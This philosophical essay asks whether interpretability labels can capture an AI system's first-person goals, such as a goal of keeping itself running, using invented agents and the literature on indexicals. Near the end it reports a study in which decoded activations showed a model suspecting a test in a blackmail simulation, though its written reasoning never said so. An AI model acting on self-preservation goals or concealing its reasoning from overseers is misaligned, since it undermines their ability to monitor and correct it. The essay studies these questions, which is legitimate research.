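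Perry could say instead that Hume and Heimson are in the same belief state but believe different things. Lewis thinks this mistakes the purpose of assigning contents to attitudes, which for him is mainly to characterise "states of the head" by their causal roles. If Heimson's state has the same causal role as Hume's, a content that differs between them can't characterise that role.

Lewis admits that Perry's scheme works as well as his own, and objects only that it is more complicated. Suppose Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that Heimson is Hume. The two men now agree about Heimson, although the psychiatrist doesn't think that he himself is Hume. Perry can say directly that they believe the same thing. Lewis says their agreement consists partly in what each ascribes to himself and partly in facts outside their heads, such as which patient the psychiatrist has been talking to. Perry and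 Lewis seem to disagree mostly about what should be called the content of a belief.

Lewis's choice has a practical advantage for reading goals from a network. If A and B are copies of one model in the same internal state, he can say that they have the same first-person goal, even though different outcomes would satisfy it for each. Someone who studied only the internal states could hope to find this shared goal, but would have to look outside them to learn which system has to run to satisfy it.

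### Wanting not to exist

The obvious rule is that a world satisfies a person's desire for a property only if the person has that property in that world. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, shows that this rule fails for Sadsack, a man who wants not to exist. Nothing can have the property of not existing, so under this rule no world satisfies Sadsack's desire, not even a world without him.

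The same problem arises when someone wants an ordinary proposition to be true. Turner wants world peace, which on Lewis's view means he wants to have the property of living in a peaceful world. If he exists in neither a peaceful world nor one at war, the peaceful one ought still to satisfy his wish, but he isn't there to have the property.

Turner's repair replaces the property with a function p, which takes an individual and returns a proposition. The rule then becomes:

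world w satisfies S's desire if and only if p(S) is true of w

For Sadsack, p(x) is the proposition that x does not exist. We judge from outside whether p(Sadsack) is true of a world, so he doesn't have to be there. In the example with the two systems, the functions give:

| Goal | p(A) | p(B) |
|---|---|---|
| "That I run" | {w1} | {w2} |
| "That A runs" | {w1} | {w1} |

A first-person goal can be treated as a function whose proposition varies with the goal's holder, whereas a goal about a named system gives the same proposition whoever holds it. Kaplan's character for "I" similarly fixes a different reference for each speaker. Turner grants that one might no longer want to call these functions properties, but he keeps what made Lewis's theory attractive, which is that Hume and Heimson believe the same thing though only Hume is right.

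### What is self-ascription?

Lewis calls the relation between a believer and a property self-ascription. Perry ascribes to himself the property of making a mess, and the corresponding relation for desire is wanting to have a property. Holton (2005) points out in his lecture notes, *Indexicals & De Se Attitudes*, that Lewis replaces propositions with properties and also moves the first-person element out of the content and into the attitude. On this view, as Feit and Capone stress, the content of Perry's belief is just the property of making a mess, with no indexical or concept of himself. A complete dictionary of contents might therefore show only "running" for a system that wants to keep itself running.

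The move into the attitude also lets Lewis avoid Perry's objection to propositions that are true for one person and false for another. Perry asked for whom the shopper believes such a proposition to be true. Lewis doesn't need to answer this, because on his account believing a property is taking oneself to have it. His account therefore depends mainly on the notion of "taking oneself" to have a property, which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever objected in 2013 to his leaving unexplained. Holton (2015), in *Primitive Self-Ascription*, also argues that recent discussions have overlooked this notion, especially those that describe the theory in terms of centred worlds.

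Wüstholz (2017), in *De Se Beliefs, Self-Ascription, and Primitiveness*, gives an example in which the property alone doesn't seem enough to make a belief first-personal. Alpha might believe "Beta is happy", or she might believe "I am such that Beta is happy". The second sentence is odd, but it contains "I", and Lewis assigns the same property to both. Lewis could perhaps answer that the sentences express a single belief and that the "I" adds nothing. That would still leave unexplained why being related to the property of standing amounts to thinking that one is standing oneself, and not just that somebody is.

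Wüstholz tries several definitions of self-ascription and finds that each fails. On one definition, self-ascribing the property of standing means identifying oneself as one of the standing things. This requires the belief "I am one of the standing things", which is itself a self-ascription and so requires another, without end.

Lewis describes self-ascription as ascribing a property to oneself under the relation of identity. He means this to exclude thoughts like the one Perry had when he saw himself in the mirrors and took himself for the other shopper.

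Wüstholz asks what the relation of identity adds. If the relation only has to hold, it can't distinguish first-person beliefs from others, because Lewis counts every belief as a self-ascription. If the thinker must also believe that the person in question is himself, the definition includes the kind of belief it was meant to explain. He could also pick out the wrong person, while some first-person beliefs seem to rule out that mistake. For example, someone in pain doesn't first identify a person and then work out that the pain belongs to that person.

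Wüstholz concludes that self-ascription must be a basic notion, which we can describe but not define in other terms. He suggests that it might involve a primitive grasp of which parts of a body are under one's immediate control. Holton agrees that Lewis needs a "fundamental, unanalyzable" notion, but objects that the theory then requires an almost Cartesian starting point. He also thinks it becomes unmanageably complex for thoughts about "we" and for sentences where the first-person pronoun is not the subject.

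In *Understanding self-ascription*, Jackson and Stoljar defend Lewis by separating his proposal about first-person belief from his proposal about beliefs concerning particular things. Lewis analyses the latter as self-ascribing a relation to the thing. On this analysis, to believe that a passing stranger is a spy is, for instance, to take oneself to be looking at a spy. This makes it sound as though every belief is really about the believer. Jackson and Stoljar argue that the worries about self-ascription come from this analysis and not from the proposal about first-person belief, which is central to the theory.

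The older theory also has an undefined notion. It holds that someone believes a proposition when it is true in every world compatible with what they believe, without defining "compatible with what they believe" in other terms. Lewis's theory can use the same formula with centred worlds. This is a good answer to the charge that he has added a new mystery, but it doesn't explain what makes a state a self-ascription.

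Lewis's paper contains the start of an explanation. He thinks that common-sense psychology implicitly defines beliefs and desires as whatever states play certain causal roles. If so, self-ascription need not be an inner act in which a thinker picks out a self and gives it a property. A system could have a first-person desire to keep running if signs that *it* was about to stop led it to prevent this, without first having to work out which system it was. Feit and Capone report a worry from the linguist James Higginbotham about whether a dog that wants a hamburger really prefers to inhabit a world in which it gets one. If wanting is a matter of causal role, the dog needs no thoughts about worlds, just as Perry's chicken needs no word for "I".

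## Is "I" special, or one more case of two names for one thing?

Some philosophers think the shopper made a familiar kind of mistake that has nothing to do with "I". The best-known sceptics are Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who wrote *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and Ofra Magidor, who wrote *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). They argue that Perry's case is an example of Frege's puzzle, which arises when someone thinks of one thing in two ways without realising it is one thing.

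"Hesperus" is an old name for a bright object in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" for one in the morning sky. Both are Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can believe, without being irrational, that Hesperus is a planet and Phosphorus isn't. But if both beliefs were simply about Venus, he would be contradicting himself. Frege proposed that each name has a sense, a way of thinking of the thing it refers to. The sense of "Hesperus" might be "the brightest object in the evening sky". The two beliefs don't contradict each other because the names have different senses.

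### Superman in the supermarket

Cappelen and Dever retell Perry's story without an "I" in the crucial belief. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. He keeps passing Superman but can't find Clark Kent. Then he realises that Superman *is* Clark Kent, so he stops looking and tells Superman to clean up.

"Clark Kent is making a mess" explains the shopper's behavior only when combined with "Superman is Clark Kent". The name "Superman" therefore passes Perry's replacement test, just as "I" did. Cappelen and Dever conclude that any two terms for the same thing can differ in what they explain, so the difference between "I" and "John Perry" is not evidence that "I" is special.

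Other famous cases have similar counterparts. Magidor imagines that Lingens's library has a book containing every truth about Hesperus. Lingens could apparently read all of it and still not know whether Phosphorus is a planet. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, adds Heimson's loyal wife, who also believes that Heimson is Hume. Her belief is as impossible as his, but it isn't about herself.

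Lewis also argued that Heimson's head matches Hume's, so the two must believe the same thing, though only Hume is right. Ninan finds a counterpart for this argument too, using Hilary Putnam's story of a distant planet where a different liquid, XYZ, fills the oceans. Oscar on Earth and his double on that planet have matching heads, and each thinks "Water contains hydrogen", but only Oscar is right. One could reply that "water" means the liquid on *my* planet, which brings the first person back. Cappelen, Dever and Magidor don't need to settle this, because they reject Lewis's premise that what people believe depends only on what is in their heads.

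Even the example of the two gods looks like a Frege case. The god on the tallest mountain knows that the god on the tallest mountain is there, but not that he himself is, much as someone might know that Hesperus is a planet but not that Phosphorus is. Ninan thinks the sceptics are ultimately wrong, but concedes that the famous cases, on which most of the literature relies, don't reveal a problem peculiar to the first person.

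### Acting without thinking "I"

Cappelen and Dever also deny that action requires first-person thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* describes their main example, a man called François who ducks to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he thinks "I am about to be shot", wants not to be shot, and thinks "If I duck, I'll not be shot". Cappelen and Dever put his name in place of "I" throughout:

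- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- He wants François not to be shot.
- He believes that if François ducks, François will not be shot.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, point out that one successful explanation of this kind would refute the claim that action always requires first-person thought.

The natural reply is that François might not know that he is François. José Luis Bermúdez has developed this into an argument, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding 'I'* sets out in three premises:

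1. An explanation fails to capture someone's reasoning if a person could have all the attitudes it mentions and still not act.
2. People with all the attitudes in an explanation like François's won't act if they believe they are not the person it names.
3. For any such explanation, someone could have all the attitudes and believe this.

It follows that explanations without a first-person attitude are always incomplete. But the first premise seems too strict. If Ani goes to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some in it, another person could have the same desire and belief but stay where they are because they fear fridges. We don't usually call the explanation of Ani's behaviour incomplete for that reason, because we take it to hold other things being equal. A sceptic can say that other things are not equal when people don't know who they are.

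Torre and Weber, in *What is Special about De Se Attitudes?*, accept that action without first-person thought is possible. They cite another example from Cappelen and Dever, a world where God causes every event. When God sees that Jones wants a beer and believes there is beer in the fridge, God makes Jones walk to the fridge. Jones needs no thought about himself, although God must know which body is Jones's. Torre and Weber defend only the weaker claim that our *best* theory of action requires first-person attitudes.

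### Two hikers and a bear

Ninan's own argument develops Perry's bear example, which Kaplan also used, into an objection to the traditional view of belief. In the version in *De Se Attitudes and Action* (Ninan 2019), Al and Betty, who both know exactly who they are, are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Both know that it is chasing Al, and both want it to leave. Al believes something he would express as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", so he rolls up.

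We can predict this from Al's belief and desire without knowing anything else about him. The prediction seems to rest on a generalisation:

Together, this belief and this desire will motivate a person to roll up in a ball, other things being equal.

On the traditional view, Al's belief is a relation to a proposition that is true or false for everyone, and Betty can believe the same proposition. To share his belief, she must have one that is true in exactly the circumstances in which the bear will leave if *Al* rolls up. She might express it to Al as "If you roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", or she might think of him as Al or as the man in the red hat. In each case she has Al's belief and Al's desire, but no reason to roll up herself, and she is more likely to call for help. The generalisation that correctly predicted Al's behaviour is therefore false on the traditional view.

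Two names for one person seem like they could cause the same trouble. Carl and Diane both want to visit Mark Twain's grave. Carl believes that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira, so he has a reason to go there. Diane believes that Samuel Clemens is buried in Elmira, which is true in the same circumstances as Carl's belief because Clemens is Twain. But she thinks Twain is buried in Poughkeepsie, so she goes there.

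A defender of the traditional view can deal with Diane by distinguishing beliefs more finely. Carl's belief is the one people express with the name "Mark Twain", and if Diane had that belief, she would have a reason to go to Elmira too. No finer distinction among Betty's beliefs about Al will help in the same way:

| Original belief | Another person's belief | True in the same circumstances? | Motivates the same action? |
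|---|---|---|---|
| Carl: "Mark Twain is buried in Elmira" | Diane: "Samuel Clemens is buried in Elmira" | yes | no |
| Carl: "Mark Twain is buried in Elmira" | Diane: "Mark Twain is buried in Elmira" | yes | yes |
| Al: "If I roll up, the bear will leave" | Betty, to Al: "If you roll up, the bear will leave" | yes | no |
| Al: "If I roll up, the bear will leave" | Betty: "If Al rolls up, the bear will leave" | yes | no |
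| Al: "If I roll up, the bear will leave" | Betty: "If I roll up, the bear will leave" | no | yes |

Only Diane's belief about "Mark Twain" matches the original in both respects. Ninan hypothesizes that if a belief isn't first-personal, someone else can always match it in both respects, but that nobody else can do so for many first-person beliefs. He considers this plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it. If he is right, this answers the Superman argument, because senses can solve that case but not Al's.

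Perhaps Betty does have the same belief as Al but can't put it into words. In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber consider this suggestion for a shopper called Susan, who watches Perry realise that he is making the mess. The extra belief would change neither what Susan does nor the role of her other beliefs about him, and the only reason to suppose she has it is to save the theory.

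Cappelen and Dever answer instead that Al and Betty have different actions available. Only Al can perform the action *that Al rolls up*, so other things are not equal. Ninan replies that both can perform the ordinary action of rolling up. The generalisation was about that action, and it still makes the wrong prediction for Betty. This reply seems right, since we could hardly compare people's behaviour if no two people ever did the same thing.

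A sceptic could instead rewrite the generalisation to mention whom the belief is about. Anyone who wants the bear to leave, and who believes of the person they in fact are that it will leave if that person rolls up, has a reason to roll up. This covers Al but not Betty, without requiring a first-person belief. But it fails for a hiker who sees himself in a mirror and takes himself for someone else. The sceptic would have to exclude such confusion, as in the case of François. In the Superman story, the sceptic can do this by requiring that the shopper knows that Superman is Clark Kent. Here the requirement would be that the hiker knows that *he himself* is the man in the mirror, which is a first-person belief. Unless the sceptic can exclude the confusion in some other way, the explanation still needs a first-person belief.

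### What a complete book leaves out

Torre and Weber add that the two kinds of ignorance differ in what resolves them. Someone unsure whether Hesperus is Phosphorus can find out from objective information, which they define as information that holds equally for everyone in a world. An example is the fact that one object is the brightest in both the evening and the morning sky. Lingens could learn what he wanted to know about Phosphorus from Magidor's book about Hesperus if the book included this fact and he understood both names in their usual senses.

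Suppose, however, that Ani and Aren know nothing, not even who they are, and each receives a book of every objective truth about the world. They now have the same information, and all of it is equally true for both. It would be odd if Ani could rationally conclude "I am Ani" while Aren concluded "I am Aren", because nothing in the book gives them a reason to reach different conclusions.

Torre and Weber acknowledge a weakness in this argument. People often think of things by how they relate to the thinker, for example as "the man I met in the shop this morning". In a world with two qualitatively identical regions, there may be no impersonal description that picks out the right man. Many ordinary Frege cases therefore can't be settled by objective information either. This doesn't help the sceptics much, since it suggests that first-person thought is involved in more cases than we assumed.

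Torre and Weber also construct a Frege case with no first-person element. God makes one of each of the five regular solids, each with a different mass and speed. Gottlob unknowingly names the same solid twice, as "Cube" for its shape and "10-kg" for its mass. He believes that Cube moves at 30 km/h and 10-kg at 40 km/h. Objective information would be enough to correct him.

Their other example is Lewis's two gods after each has found out which god he is. They now know everything, so neither is confused about any identity, and this can't be a Frege case. Yet one thinks "I am on the tallest mountain" and the other thinks "I am on the coldest mountain". If their beliefs were only relations to propositions that are true for everyone and that both can believe, the two gods' beliefs would not differ. Stalnaker defended the traditional view against Lewis in 1981, but in 2016 he drew a similar conclusion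 from such a case, writing that it is a mistake to think there is "no special problem of self-locating attitudes".

We can still count the gods as agreeing, because the second god can think "You are on the tallest mountain" about the first. Torre and Weber accept this, but point out that we can also classify beliefs in a way that separates "I" from "you", and that only this classification captures the difference in perspective.

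### What Perry meant by "essential"

Perry explained in 2022 that he had called an indexical essential when it conveys information that other ways of referring to the same thing would not. In his example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon. Then she looks at her watch, says "The meeting starts now", and runs off. "Now" and "noon" refer to the same time, but only her second remark tells Fred why she is leaving. The word "now" is essential to what Fred learns, but not to Jane's leaving. Ruth Millikan and Derek Ball go further and doubt that minds contain indexicals at all.

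This removes much of the disagreement about François, but it doesn't by itself answer the Superman argument, since someone can also learn something from "Superman is making a mess" that they wouldn't learn from "Clark Kent is making a mess". Perry's distinction between what people believe and how they believe it applies to names too. According to de Ponte's *Demystifying the Myth*, Magidor herself allows that Perry's view could arguably deal with Frege's puzzle in general.

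De Ponte argues that the sceptics overlook one of Perry's two kinds of example. In the first kind, such as the shopper's, one person believes the same thing in two ways, and these examples have counterparts that use names instead of "I". In the second, such as Hume and Heimson's, two people believe different things in the same way, and she thinks these have no such counterparts. Oscar and his double seem to be an exception, unless "water" implicitly refers to the thinker's own planet.

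Perry calls it efficiency when the same sentence or movement does different things for different individuals, as with the chickens and their corn. He suggests that nature relies on this to use one design for millions of creatures, each of which has to act in its own surroundings. If the bear turned on Betty, the state that made Al roll up would be the right one for her too.

Those who reject the sceptics' view still disagree about how to describe this state. But Ninan points out that Lewis and Perry both think a relation to a proposition that is true for everyone can't explain why Al acts as he does.

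### Finer labels for agent-7

If the sceptics are right, the two labels for agent-7's goal are like "Clark Kent" and "Superman". A concept dictionary would need separate features for agent-7 as, for example, the system named in a document and the assistant in the current conversation. Researchers could distinguish these features with more specific labels, and each label would refer to agent-7 whichever system had the feature. This might require a larger dictionary and more careful labelling, but not a new kind of label.

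If Ninan and Torre and Weber are right, finer descriptions won't be enough. Suppose agent-7 and agent-8 both represent that agent-7's work will survive a restart if agent-7 saves it, and both have the goal that it survives. Agent-7 saves the work, while agent-8 sends agent-7 a reminder. We could replace "agent-7" in the label with "the system named in the document" or "the system on the third server". But agent-8 could have all these features and still only send a reminder, just as Betty could think of Al in many ways and never roll up.

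The label "if I save my work, it will survive" fits a state that would lead either system to save. But in agent-8 that state would be about agent-8's work, so the label doesn't describe one state of affairs that both systems represent. Researchers could apply it only if they knew which system had the feature and how that system used it.

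## What would a dictionary show when a system discovers that it is the culprit?

Suppose agent-7 and agent-8 each run a job that compresses old files on a shared disk, and one of the jobs has a fault that corrupts the files. Every file carries the number of the job that wrote it, and the corrupt ones all carry the number 4412. Agent-7 has the goal that whoever is writing the corrupt files stops. It assumes agent-8 is to blame and asks it to halt, but corrupt files keep appearing. Finally, agent-7 looks up its own job number, finds that it is 4412, and halts the job.

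Agent-7 is in the same position as Perry in the supermarket. It believed all along that job 4412 was corrupting files, and it had the goal of stopping this, so neither the belief nor the goal explains why it halted its own job when it did. A person would express what changed by saying "I am writing the corrupt files".

Suppose also that researchers have a concept dictionary for agent-7 with no practical faults. It captures the whole of every activation, and each label fits both what activates the feature and what the feature does. The strengths in this table are invented:

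| Label | While searching | Just before halting its job |
|---|---|---|
| "corrupt files" | 5 | 5 |
| "culprit" | 4 | 4 |
| "job 4412" | 4 | 4 |
| "agent-8" | 3 | 0 |
| "agent-7" | 0 | 3 |
| "first-person pronouns" | 0 | 3 |
| "me" | 0 | 4 |
| "halting a job" | 2 | 5 |

Several of these labels can't explain the change. "Agent-8" drops to zero, but ruling out agent-8 gives agent-7 no reason to halt its own job, since a third agent might be using the disk. "Halting a job" was already active when agent-7 was asking agent-8 to halt, and it doesn't specify whose job. "Job 4412" refers to the right job from the start and never changes.

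That leaves "first-person pronouns", "agent-7" and "me". For each, we can look for a case where the feature's activation rises in the same way but agent-7 has no reason to halt its job.

### "First-person pronouns"

This is a real label from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing concept dictionaries. A language model wrote it for a feature of Pythia-70M, a research model so small that it is weak evidence about what current models contain. The feature is active on about one token in 390.

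The website also lists the next tokens that the feature's direction makes more likely by the largest amount. They include "celand", "stanbul", "reland" and "rene", which look like the ends of Iceland, Istanbul, Ireland and Irene. This suggests that the feature has as much to do with the letter I as with the self, but the evidence is weak because the list leaves out what later layers do with the feature.

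Labels for the same feature can also differ. Neuronpedia shows two labels, from different labelling models, for one feature of Gemma-2-27B, a larger open model from Google. One label is "first person singular", and the other describes first- and second-person pronouns that mark the speaker or addressee, which would include "you". Another feature in the same dictionary has the label "first-person pronouns", and a second label on Neuronpedia adds "we" and "our".

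A feature that responded perfectly to first-person pronouns would still not represent what changes when agent-7 discovers that it is the culprit, because the feature can respond to anyone's "I". Suppose that agent-8 wrongly suspects its own job and sends agent-7 the message "I am writing the corrupt files". The features "corrupt files", "culprit" and "first-person pronouns" would all be strongly active in agent-7, but agent-7 would have a reason to wait for agent-8 to stop. Agent-7 could also make its discovery without any pronoun, by reading a log entry that lists job 4412 under the current session.

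### Understanding the word "I"

A model might work out whom the word "I" refers to, as well as respond to the word itself. In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) tested this in four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They used 1,600 multiple-choice questions, 400 each for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers checked a quarter of them.

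The right answers depend on quotation marks. In "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to the narrator, but in "Peter says, 'I am smart'" it refers to Peter. Half the questions came with a story that favoured the wrong reading. For example, the story might describe Peter as arrogant, so that he seems likely to be praising himself, but the sentence that follows would have no quotation marks.

The models interpreted "I" correctly 99 per cent of the time on average when it was outside quotation marks. Inside quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed above 94 per cent and Claude reached 89 per cent, but DeepSeek fell to 17 per cent when the story favoured the narrator. The models did much worse on the other words. When "here" was outside quotation marks, they relied almost entirely on what the story suggested. Claude and Gemini always took "tomorrow" to mean the day after the narrator was speaking,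 even when the word was part of somebody else's quoted speech.

These tests measure whether a model can apply the rule for "I" to a narrator or a character. A model could answer every question correctly without applying the rule to itself, just as an amnesiac could read his own diary and understand every "I" without realising that he wrote it. Oğuz and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which models including GPT-4o did very badly with the Turkish "I" in sentences that omit the pronoun, as Turkish allows. If understanding the word were the same as thinking of oneself, we would have to consider whether GPT-4o could think of itself in English but hardly at all in Turkish.

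The blogger anotherpanacea makes a related distinction in *What "I" Means, Technically*. In "surface indexicality", a chatbot's "I" refers to whoever is in the assistant role in the conversation. Similarly, when an actor playing Hamlet says "I will avenge my father", the "I" refers to Hamlet, and the audience can understand this without thinking that the actor plans revenge. In "constitutive self-location", a system represents itself as one particular thing within the world it models. The essay claims that current chatbots have only surface indexicality, but it offers no measurements. Experiments could partly test this claim. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of 25 open models internally mark messages in their own conversational role.

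### "Agent-7"

A feature for the name would pick out the right system and would not respond to agent-8's "I", but it could be active without agent-7 recognising that the name refers to itself. Suppose that only the operators use the name "agent-7", and that it appears nowhere in agent-7's instructions. Agent-7 reads their report that agent-7 is writing the corrupt files. The features for "agent-7", "culprit" and "corrupt files" are then all active together, and the system correctly believes that agent-7 is the culprit. But it doesn't know that it is agent-7, so it asks the operators to tell agent-7 to stop.

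The name therefore fails Perry's replacement test. It explains why agent-7 halted its own job only if we add that agent-7 would have accepted "I am agent-7". A language model could plausibly not know such a thing about itself. As anotherpanacea points out, chatbots are well known for getting facts about themselves wrong.

The label "AI assistant" does worse, because it fits agent-8 equally well. A more specific description, such as "the agent that started job 4412", fits only agent-7, but if agent-7 didn't know which job it had started, it could believe that this agent was the culprit without realizing that it was the agent in question. The description "the agent running in this session" would work for agent-7, but only because "this" is another indexical, so it doesn't show that "I" is just one more name.

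### "Me"

Suppose researchers find a feature that becomes active when agent-7 looks up the number of its own job, but not when it reads agent-8's message or the operators' report. Because the feature doesn't respond to other people's "I" or to the name, they label it "me". This label fits the change better than any other in the table.

Suppose someone finds a printout of the right-hand column without its heading. It lists "me" at 4, "culprit" at 4, "corrupt files" at 5 and "halting a job" at 5. The reader could not tell from these entries which agent had the faulty job without knowing whose features they were, just as an unsigned note with the words "It was me" doesn't identify its writer. If agent-8 had been the culprit and had discovered it, its printout could have contained the same four entries.

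*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) illustrates indexical signs with a weathervane, which indicates the direction of the wind because the wind turns it. A photograph of a weathervane is of little use to a sailor who doesn't know where and when someone took it. Likewise, someone reading a feature labelled "me" has to know which system it was active in and, if the goal concerns the present, when it was active.

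"Me" is also an odd label, because researchers write the labels and "me" ordinarily refers to whoever writes it. Readers have to treat the label as if the system had written it.

A method that Anthropic published in May 2026 raises this problem in practice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the original's activations in sentences, and another to rebuild the activations from those sentences. The descriptions can therefore contain whole thoughts, not just items from a fixed list.

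The method was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulation that tested whether the model would blackmail an engineer after learning that he was going to retire it and was having an affair. The model didn't blackmail him, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. But the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

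The network that produced this sentence was not the one in the test, and nobody was trying to manipulate it. We take "me" to refer to Opus 4.6 because we know the sentence describes that model's activations.

It is also unclear how much we can infer from the word "me". The describing network often produces made-up details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than specific claims, especially themes that recur over several tokens. They did check the suspicion of being tested, and found that it appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. But these checks would presumably have given the same results if the sentence had ended with "designed to manipulate the AI", so they don't show that the suspicion was first-personal.

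### The argument in premises

The three candidates suggest a general argument against labels:

1. A feature's label means the same to every reader, whichever system the feature is active in.
2. No description that means the same to everyone has first-person content.
3. Adding such descriptions together only produces a longer description of the same kind.
4. So no set of labels has first-person content.

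Premise 3 is Perry's point that a chain of descriptions still needs an "I" at the end. Premise 2 depends on the cases that Perry and Lewis described, and those who think "I" is just another name will reject it. Premise 1 looks the safest, because a dictionary is meant to let people other than the system understand what its features stand for. A defender of the argument could say that "me" isn't a proper label until somebody explains it in words that everyone can use.

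Researchers could explain the label "me" by replacing it with "refers to the system in which this feature is active". Every reader would understand these words in the same way, but they pick out agent-7 when the feature is active in agent-7, and agent-8 when it is active in agent-8. The label gives a rule of the kind Kaplan called a character, but it is not itself an indexical such as "I".

"Means the same" could therefore mean that a label gives the same rule everywhere, or that it picks out the same thing everywhere. The argument needs premises 1 and 2 to be true on the same reading:

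| "Means the same" is taken as | Premise 1, for the new label | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same rule | True | Perry's cases don't support it |
| Picks out the same thing | False | Perry's cases support it |

The descriptions in Perry's cases, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", refer to the same person no matter who thinks them. So his cases give no reason to think that a rule whose result varies from one system to another must miss what is first-personal about a state. The argument seems convincing only if we overlook the change of meaning between premises 1 and 2.

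One could object that the new label is still a description, so we should apply the replacement test to it too. Suppose agent-7 can see a screen that shows the active features of some system, but not the system's name. It reads there that the system in which this feature is active is the culprit. The screen shows agent-7's own features, but agent-7 doesn't know this, so it keeps searching. To make it halt its own job, we would have to add "and I am the system on the screen".

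So the label can't replace what agent-7 thinks, but it can correctly describe a state that agent-7 is already in, which is what researchers need it for. A label can record that a state has first-person content without having that content itself, just as an English textbook can explain what a French word means without containing a French sentence. Even if no set of labels has first-person content, researchers could still use labels to identify the states that do.

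### What counts as "the system"

One weakness of the new label is that the word "system" is ambiguous. Agent-7 and agent-8 might be two running copies of one model. If "the system" means the model, the feature in agent-7 concerns both copies, and discovering that "the system" is at fault would give both a reason to halt. If it means the running copy, only agent-7 has a reason to halt. It could also mean the assistant in the current conversation, which is what anotherpanacea takes a chatbot's "I" to refer to. That assistant might continue on a different server, or even with a different model if the operators swapped one in partway through.

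In the disk example, the running copy and the assistant in the conversation are effectively the same, because agent-7 controls its job by writing commands in that conversation. Researchers could distinguish the two only if they were separated, for example if the operators moved the conversation to another server and left the old job running.

Following the rule isn't enough for a first-person goal either. On most computers, the name "localhost" refers to whichever computer uses it. A program with this name in its settings will connect to its own machine wherever someone installs it, but we wouldn't usually say the machine has a goal about itself. A feature's label describes what the feature refers to, but not whether its causal role makes it part of wanting something.

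### Two copies with one readout

Suppose now that agent-7 and agent-8 are exact copies, have received exactly the same text, and each have the first-person goal "that I keep running". If x₇ and x₈ are their activations, and r is the procedure that turns activations into a list of labels and strengths, then:

x₇ = x₈, so r(x₇) = r(x₈)

Both agents produce the same readout, but their goals concern different systems. If the operators stop agent-8 and leave agent-7 running, agent-7's goal is satisfied and agent-8's is not. No procedure that takes only the activations as input can show which system a goal concerns, because it would have to give different results for identical inputs. A larger dictionary, descriptions in whole sentences, or a future tool wouldn't help if the activations were still the only input.

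The difficulty is specific to first-person goals. If both copies had the goal "that agent-7 keeps running", they would again share a readout, but "agent-7" would correctly identify the system both goals are about. The result also doesn't depend on whether we side with Lewis or Perry about Heimson and Hume, since both would accept that different outcomes satisfy the two copies' first-person goals.

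Equal activations are possible in practice, though unusual. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order of addition in a language model can depend on how many requests a server processes together, which varies with how busy it is. If the server receives the same requests again, with the same software and hardware, it computes exactly the same numbers.

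Copies on two busy servers would therefore usually have slightly different activations. These differences don't identify the copies, because they come from how many other requests each server is handling, and a single copy run twice would show them too. The operators could instead give each copy its own name in its instructions. The readouts would then contain different names, but we would still have to find out whether each copy took the name to be its own.

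### Two things "represent" can mean

Whether the copies reveal a failure depends on what we want a dictionary to do. If representing a first-person goal means distinguishing it from other inner states, such as wanting agent-7 to keep running, then the copies reveal no failure. They are in the same inner state, so the dictionary should give them the same readout.

We might instead want the dictionary to identify whom the goal is about. A readout of a first-person goal can't do this alone, but it can if we also know which system it came from and when. Researchers studying a single model already know this, but a company that pooled readouts from thousands of copies without recording their sources would not. It could learn that some copy had found itself at fault, but not which one to stop.

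Distinguishing the states in the first place may be harder. In the table, "agent-7" and "me" became active at the same moment. If agent-7 knows its own name, nearly everything in its ordinary work that concerns "me" also concerns "agent-7", so learning separate features for the two would do little to lower a sparse autoencoder's training loss.

The reason is the penalty in its training loss. Suppose the two features have directions of length 1 at right angles and are always active together at the strengths in the table, 3 and 4. As separate features, they add (3 + 4)λ = 7λ to the loss. A single feature along their combined direction would rebuild the activation equally well but add only √(3² + 4²)λ = 5λ, so training would favour it.

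A labeller would find agent-7's name throughout the texts that activate the feature, and would probably label it "agent-7". Training would produce separate features for "agent-7" and "I" only if the texts included enough cases where the two concepts differ, such as agent-7 reading a report about itself without knowing its own name.

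## Can the first person lie in how a feature is used?

If training gives agent-7 a single feature for both its name and "me", no label can separate the two. But researchers might still find out which one the feature stands for by looking at what it leads agent-7 to do. Some philosophers think a thought is first-personal only because of its role in the thinker, not because of anything special about its content.

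### An inner name tied to action

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990, later revised), Millikan agrees with Perry that people need a special way of thinking about themselves to act, but she denies that it works like the word "I".

Anyone who interprets an indexical must use the context to find its referent. Suppose you get an undated postcard from Barcelona that says "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". The word "I" refers to whoever wrote the card, but this rule doesn't tell you who that is, so your friend Alvin had to sign it. The rule doesn't help you do anything about Alvin either, because knowing that he wrote the card doesn't tell you where he is now. Millikan concludes that a sign isn't useful for action just because it is indexical.

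Ruth Millikan thinks that people need know-how. She calls her inner name for herself "@RM", and it stands for a person whose behaviour she knows how to control directly. She might also have ordinary names and descriptions for Ruth Millikan, but if she had amnesia, they would not be connected to her abilities. "@RM" and "Ruth Millikan" refer to the same person but are connected to different things inside her.

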